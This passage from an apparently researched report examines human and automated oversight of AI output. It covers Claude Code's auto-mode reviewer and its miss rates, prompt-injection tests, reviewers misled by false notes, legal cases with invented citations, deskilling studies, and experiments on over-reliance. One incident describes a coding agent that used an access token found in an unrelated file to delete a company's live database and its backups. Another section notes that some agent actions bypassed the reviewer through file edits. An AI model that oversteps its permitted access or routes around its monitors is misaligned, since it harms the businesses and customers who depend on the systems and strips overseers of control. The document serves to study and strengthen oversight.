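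A fast filter first decides whether to allow an action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons about what the command would do, whether it breaks a rule, such as the one against destroying shared data, and whether the user authorised it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

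Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work by its staff, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real cases of overreach) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a higher criterion in signal detection theory, because it removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions both stages together would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. The fast filter alone would block nine dangerous actions and about 850 harmless ones, and most developers wouldn't put up with that many false alarms.

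Even a low false alarm rate matters when interpreting how often the reviewer blocks actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. But with 26 reviewed actions per session, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce a block in about 10% of sessions even if none of the actions were dangerous.

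With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they include no overreach that everybody overlooked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

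Some actions also never reach the automated reviewer. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that used ambiguous requests. In that test, more than a third of the actions that changed something bypassed the reviewer because the agent carried them out by editing project files.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

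Another test covered *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 such attacks ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the reviewer had very few attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's agent, Codex. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

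### When a second reviewer adds protection

A firm might use both a person and an automated reviewer, or two automated reviewers. The second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do.

Real reviewers are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose one error in ten is of a kind that none of the reviewers can recognise, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the others. Each still misses 20% overall, but extra reviewers soon stop helping:

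| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | One error in ten hidden from all | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

*Share of errors that every reviewer misses.*

At least 10% of errors get through, however many such reviewers the firm adds. If ten out of a hundred bid comparisons are wrong, an average of at least one gets past review, compared with well under one if the reviewers missed errors independently.

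In Anthropic's test with the planted commands, the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed. Both stopped 137 and both missed 110, when about 100 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, and some commands probably looked harmless to both. Adding the testers' judgement to the automated reviewer's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who read carefully would contribute more, but would also need to notice problems that the automated reviewer misses.

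Two AI models may share blind spots, since Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same version of a question. Giving the reviewer different information can help. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the agent can't pass on an error through a persuasive but mistaken argument.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by relying on each other's work. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this by having language models audit code for security holes with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each function came in two versions, one with a known hole and one with it repaired. Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes, either to report a safety check that was missing (a false assurance) or to report that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm).

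Across 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations, false assurances reduced the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the missing check and found it. Similarly, a model reviewing a bid comparison might investigate a note that one total looks wrong but accept a note that all the totals are right, because the assurance gives it a reason not to look.

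The models had the code, so they could have tested every claim. Telling them to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first, but the improvement did not reappear on new data. A similar warning had barely helped in Lijo's experiment. Adding a separate step before the audit did help. The model compared each note with the code, and the audit then went ahead with the refuted notes marked. This raised accuracy when assurances were false by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

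Liu and Gao studied only C and C++ functions removed from their surrounding programs, and the analyser's correct notes improved accuracy by only two points, so it helped little even when it was right. A more useful tool might deserve some deference. Still, a firm that uses a second model to review the first would do well to withhold the first model's claim to have checked its work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

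A reviewer that never accepted a wrong answer would make these estimates unnecessary, and computer proof checkers in mathematics come close to this. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

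The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the day after its release. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The certificate rests on four criteria, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier for Lean proofs written by AI, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026):

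- *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, so Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people built all of it without errors and got the same result.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition and found that they matched.
- *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

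Computers can settle all of these except the first. People have to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but for that they only need to read some definitions, not 17 million lines. The checkers apply the same rules to every proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careful or honest. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

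Readers still have to trust the checkers. A bug in one could let a false step through, so it helps to have several that share no code. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude had a part in both the proof and its verification. Other people also ran the checks themselves, so nobody has to rely on Claude's report of the outcome. A proof can be checked without being understood, and two days after this one was released, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood it.

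Most work has no such checker because nobody has written down exactly what would make it right. For example, a company choosing a supplier has no formal rule for which one is best and no way to prove that one will deliver on time. The automated reviewer in Claude Code has the same difficulty when it decides whether "clean up the PR" authorises a particular command, because the answer depends on what the user meant.

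A computer can sometimes prove that code meets a written specification, but someone still has to write the specification and notice what it leaves out. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed every supplied test because the tests did not cover every requirement. A specification for the billing task would have exposed the defect only if its author had remembered to include refunds.

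## Cases from practice where review failed or reviewers lost skill

Most work can't be checked by software the way a formal proof can, so a person has to read it. Well-documented failures show who was supposed to read it, how long that would have taken, and who bore the consequences when it wasn't done.

### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of a man serving life in prison for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials to summarise. The brief he filed contained witnesses who didn't exist and testimony nobody had given, including a description of the gunman's clothes. In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

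Aarons was responsible for checking the brief. Reading the full transcript of a murder trial might take days, but he could have caught the invented witnesses in minutes by searching it for each name. He told the court he had presumed that ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary". The client, who had the most to lose, still had his appeal pending in September, and a public defender had just taken it over.

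A $5,000 fine alone gives lawyers little reason to check. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each takes two minutes to look up, and an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $300. Checking them all saves money only if more than 6% of unchecked briefs would lead to a fine. Some courts impose much heavier penalties. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

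### False citations that passed several readers

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two non-existent cases when it opposed a pair of Romanian extradition appeals. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the errors began in a document the CPS prepared in 2025, and a junior barrister repeated them in a later one. Nobody identified them at the permission stage, although the court had both documents. In their main written argument, filed in February 2026, the barristers no longer relied on the two cases but didn't tell the court they were false.

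Any of these readers could have looked up the two citations in a few minutes, but each may have assumed that an earlier reader had done it. The junior barrister eventually questioned the citations internally, shortly before the other side raised them. Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that the judge dismissed both appeals. The prosecutors therefore still won, and the unchecked citations mainly wasted other people's time and lost the service some credibility.

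Senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases by the same CPS lawyer and found no similar problems, according to Legal Futures. Reports of failures rarely include the number of other cases checked. Finding no similar problems in 78 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the review, which cost about A$440,000. In October the Associated Press reported that the review cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a model from OpenAI.

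Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. The original listed about 140 sources, so looking them all up at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours, a tiny part of the work on a contract that size. Deloitte said it had resolved the matter with its client, but that doesn't explain why nobody checked the references.

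Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. One of the invented works was a book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field. Someone who didn't know her field would have had to look the book up, because its title was plausible. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations still stood. But readers who had relied on the original report had to work out for themselves which of its claims were still supported.

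### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups stored with it.

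Nobody had a chance to review that command. Crane relied on written rules against destructive actions by the agent and on safeguards that Cursor advertised. Railway's system carried out any deletion request that came with a valid token. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. He writes that every Railway token could do this. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

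Protecting the volume would have taken little work, because Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them through its website, though not when software made them directly. An approval prompt might have helped less, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane would have had to look up which volume that was to spot the mistake.

Customers arrived at the rental firms on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, starting from a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway later recovered the data. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

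### What case reports leave out

Case reports can't be used to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, or how often failures occur, because nobody publishes a report when a lawyer finds an invented citation and removes it before filing. They also make checking look easier than it is, because readers already know which line was wrong. A fair estimate of the effort has to include the time spent checking output that turns out to be sound. Most of the checks in these four cases, such as looking up citations or delaying deletions, would still be little trouble if done every time.

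The largest collection of legal cases is a database maintained by Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few where this was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases by late November. Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Courts receive millions of filings a year, but nobody knows how many were written with AI, so the total can't be turned into a failure rate.

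Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. In a copy from the end of May 2026, 30 of the 50 most recent entries involved people representing themselves. They may not know how to look up a case or that they need to, so their errors are weak evidence about how well professionals review AI output. Other counts use different rules. For example, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

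The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models, but part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

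Court filings also get unusually hostile scrutiny because the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can look up a citation. No opposing party checks a purchasing manager's bid comparison, so a similar error there might never come to light. Failures involving AI agents are easier to notice, but it can be hard to tell whether the agent caused them. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* relays a newspaper's claim, based on the newspaper's own sources, that an agent deleted the edited programmes. The producers blame a "technical breakdown".

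### Doctors working without the AI they had got used to

The people in these cases could have found the errors if they had looked. Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough may lose the ability to find errors, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

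Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The centres chose which examinations used AI by date, so doctors didn't reserve it for their hardest patients.

The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Critics pointed to workload. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have been healthier.

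The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also lower than before AI was introduced, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Lost skill could explain this if the doctors lost so much that even AI couldn't make up for it, but three months is a short time to lose that much. A change in patients or workload could lower both rates. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform without AI.

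### Developers who never learn the skill

A new employee may never learn the skill that an experienced one could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic in a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software developers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them used Trio to write two short features, and half had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had used.

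Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write everything scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it produced, scored 65% or more. The developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. Because access to AI was randomly assigned, the results do show that it reduced learning on this task, but not how much the developers would remember months later or whether those with AI would catch up after more practice.

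### How lost skill lets errors through

In signal detection theory, a reviewer who loses skill loses sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones. If the purchasing manager's sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 and the manager still rejects 16% of sound drafts, the manager catches 50% of faulty drafts instead of 84%. More faulty drafts then get through than before, even if the AI produces half as many.

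A bored manager who still knows how to compare bids can start paying attention again, but one who has forgotten how, or never learned, can read every line and still miss the error. Lost skill also makes it slower to do the work by hand. This raises *h* in the cost model, so using the AI looks better by comparison and the manager practises even less. The firm may not notice the lost skill for a long time, because the AI's mistakes are rare and the manager still signs everything on time.

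### What overseeing agents took in one laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe reviewing that takes a great deal of skill. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those across the group. Its results fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed if the scientists had checked only the output.

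A check of the agent's steps showed that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The result was correct because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies, so the correct result was no reason to trust the agent with the next data set.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. As a quick check, the lead researcher plotted the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the legs still alternate on the plot if every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. The code still runs, so a reviewer has to know about this error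 to look for it.

The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell an agent beforehand. Detailed instructions prevent some mistakes, but the person writing them has to do more of the thinking. One scientist also worried that such instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. This is the trade-off between *g* and *e* in the cost model, since time spent on instructions can reduce errors.

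Reading an agent's full record afterwards is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take half an hour at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong. So although the "confession" that PocketOS's agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the data is plausible, it can't prove what led to the deletion.

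Passi and Singh conclude that oversight needs four things: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly supply the last, through pause buttons and approval prompts, because those are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The fieldwork covered one laboratory, where scientists were deliberately looking for faults, so it doesn't show how often agents take such shortcuts. Researchers under pressure to publish would probably look less closely.

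### The legal duty to make oversight possible

Professional rules require lawyers to verify what they file, whatever tool they used. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead places a duty on companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. They must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

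Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a detection rate that reviewers must achieve. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. In Skitka's experiment with students, explaining the bias reduced one kind of error but not the other.

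The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether a required reviewer protects people or takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it. The public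 would be able to review the justification and evidence.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where the public blamed operators for failures that automation had helped to cause.

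Doctors may also be given responsibility for overseeing AI without the means to exercise it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be harmless, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but overruling it means documenting and justifying the decision, and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor therefore has a reason to defer even when confident that the AI is wrong. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that doctors need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

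The crumple zone idea fits only some of the reviewers who get blamed. Aarons had the transcript, the authority to change the brief and an easy way to check it. The local counsel in a Delaware case was closer to a crumple zone. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he received a brief with invented authorities at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only the other two, even though the local counsel had accepted responsibility. So courts can take into account how much control a person had.

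A common reply to Green and Elish is that an accountable reviewer is still better than none. Even a poor reviewer catches some errors, and one who could lose a licence has a reason to check. Someone harmed by a mistake also knows whom to hold responsible, whereas removing the reviewer wouldn't automatically make the developer liable.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose officials working by hand wrongly refuse 4% of benefit claims, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. If an official reviews the algorithm's refusals and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, 7% of claims are still wrongly refused. Defenders of oversight would point out that this is better than using the algorithm alone. But if the agency adopted the algorithm only because it could promise human review, the promise has raised wrongful refusals from 4% to 7%, which is the harm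 Green describes.

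## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch more of an AI's errors. A fair test also counts how often people reject correct advice, because otherwise a method that only made people distrust the AI would look successful.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's gives people something to compare it with. If they see the AI's answer first, they may look only for reasons to keep it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A quarter of the time, a simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others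 had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs, the figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forcing undid just under half of the harm. The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

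Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67%, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures. If forcing adds 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and takes away 5 when it is right, it lowers overall accuracy for any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

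Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted their system tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff may catch fewer errors if their firm picks the tool they prefer.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested answering before seeing AI advice, without combining it with other measures. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was that the silence showed a lack of engagement. Of the 160 trainees who received AI advice, half answered before seeing it.

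The advice was misleading in half of the scenarios. In those, trainees who answered first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that answering first improves accuracy if more than about 6% of advice is wrong. The threshold is very uncertain, because the trial was too small to measure a one-point loss on good advice.

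*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before judging for themselves. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty from witness statements. The procedure imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

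The heart-sound trial, however, found no benefit from having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. People who are unsure of their first answer may treat the AI's answer as a correction.

Answering before seeing the AI's output can also take as long as doing the job without AI. If the purchasing manager had to compare all the bids first, that would take the full 60 minutes the AI was supposed to save. Writing down one delivery date and one total first might take two minutes, but it would protect only against errors in those two items.

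### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation is supposed to expose bad reasoning, so that people can reject the answer that depends on it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this on three tasks, with about 100 people in each version of each task. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a short argument for logic questions.

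Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have found the AI more convincing with explanations, whether it was right or wrong.

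In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suspected that explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because they didn't make checking easier. They ran five studies with 731 people in total, most of whom had to find the true exit from a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

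On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze of that size alone takes much more effort than following a line and checking whether it crosses a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were hard to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

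The two sets of results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. Highlighted phrases don't make a beer review much quicker to judge, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether the phrases are representative. A reader given an argument for one answer to a logic question still has to work through the other answers. But people can check a path through a maze almost at a glance.

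A firm should therefore ask whether an explanation helps people find errors faster. When a manager checks a bid comparison, a page reference beside every figure might help, but a paragraph arguing for one supplier probably won't. Lijo's model of checking time shows the possible benefit when 5% of drafts are wrong. If the references halved the average time the manager needs to find a mistake, the ideal review would still take about nine minutes but would catch 77% of mistakes instead of 54%.

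Errors were easier for reviewers to catch in the mazes than in real documents, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. With a real document, an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a page reference doesn't reveal a clause that the AI left out.

### Confidence labels, citations and style

Showing people how uncertain a model is should help them check the answers that need it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this, including percentages, labels, cautious wording and lists of sources, on 5,151 people. Participants read a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, then rated the answer's accuracy and how far they trusted the chatbot. The displays changed these ratings slightly, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment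 measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the displays would lead people to check more.

The effects may be small partly because people disagree about what confidence means. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

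*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured how showing an AI's uncertainty affected people's behavior. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong, and let them search the web or follow links. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background behind each uncertain word.

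None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and the more detailed ones had unwanted effects. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people search and follow links less, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. The word shading showed how improbable each word was according to the model, but a false word can have a high probability.

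Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a plain "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", had less effect, so developers can't assume that any expression of doubt will reduce over-reliance.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the error rate. Suppose a label leads the manager to catch an extra 20% of wrong drafts but also to redo an extra 10% of right ones. If ten of a hundred drafts are wrong, the label saves 1,080 minutes and wastes 540. If only two are wrong, it saves 216 minutes and wastes 588.

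According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the support is weak. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are invented or irrelevant. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources got better at telling when they could rely on the AI, but some over-reliance remained.

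Many people never open a link. Warren and colleagues report that putting the evidence behind a button in the answer itself has led people to use it more, which fits the maze results. But explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask a follow-up question, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026).

Style affects reliance even when it carries no information about accuracy. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that confident or human-like wording increases reliance. In its own experiment, people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers described it as having values. Lower reliance isn't always better, since people may reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

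The standing notice that an AI "can make mistakes" takes almost no time to read, but because it appears under every answer, it can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. There is conflicting evidence on whether it reduces over-reliance. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial in which, according to its title, such warnings failed.

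### Seeded errors

Seeded errors measure a reviewer's detection rate, and they may also keep the reviewer alert by providing something to find. Airports use them for both purposes in a method called *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the item was artificial, or that they missed one.

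Some laboratory evidence suggests that this helps people find real threats. In the luggage-search studies, the only change that helped was occasional short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. False alarms also rose, so the practice probably made people more willing to report a target without making them better at seeing one.

Seeding can therefore waste time if the reviewer already balances missed mistakes and false alarms well. In the signal detection example, when one draft in fifty is wrong, a manager following the best policy catches 56% of mistakes and rejects 3% of sound drafts. If the firm seeds one draft in twenty, about 7% of the drafts the manager sees are faulty. A manager who adjusts to that rate will catch 79% of mistakes and reject 11% of sound drafts. Over a hundred real drafts, the extra catches save about 245 minutes, but the extra false alarms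 waste about 480. If the manager has stopped reading carefully, though, and the seeds restore their attention, the firm may gain a great deal.

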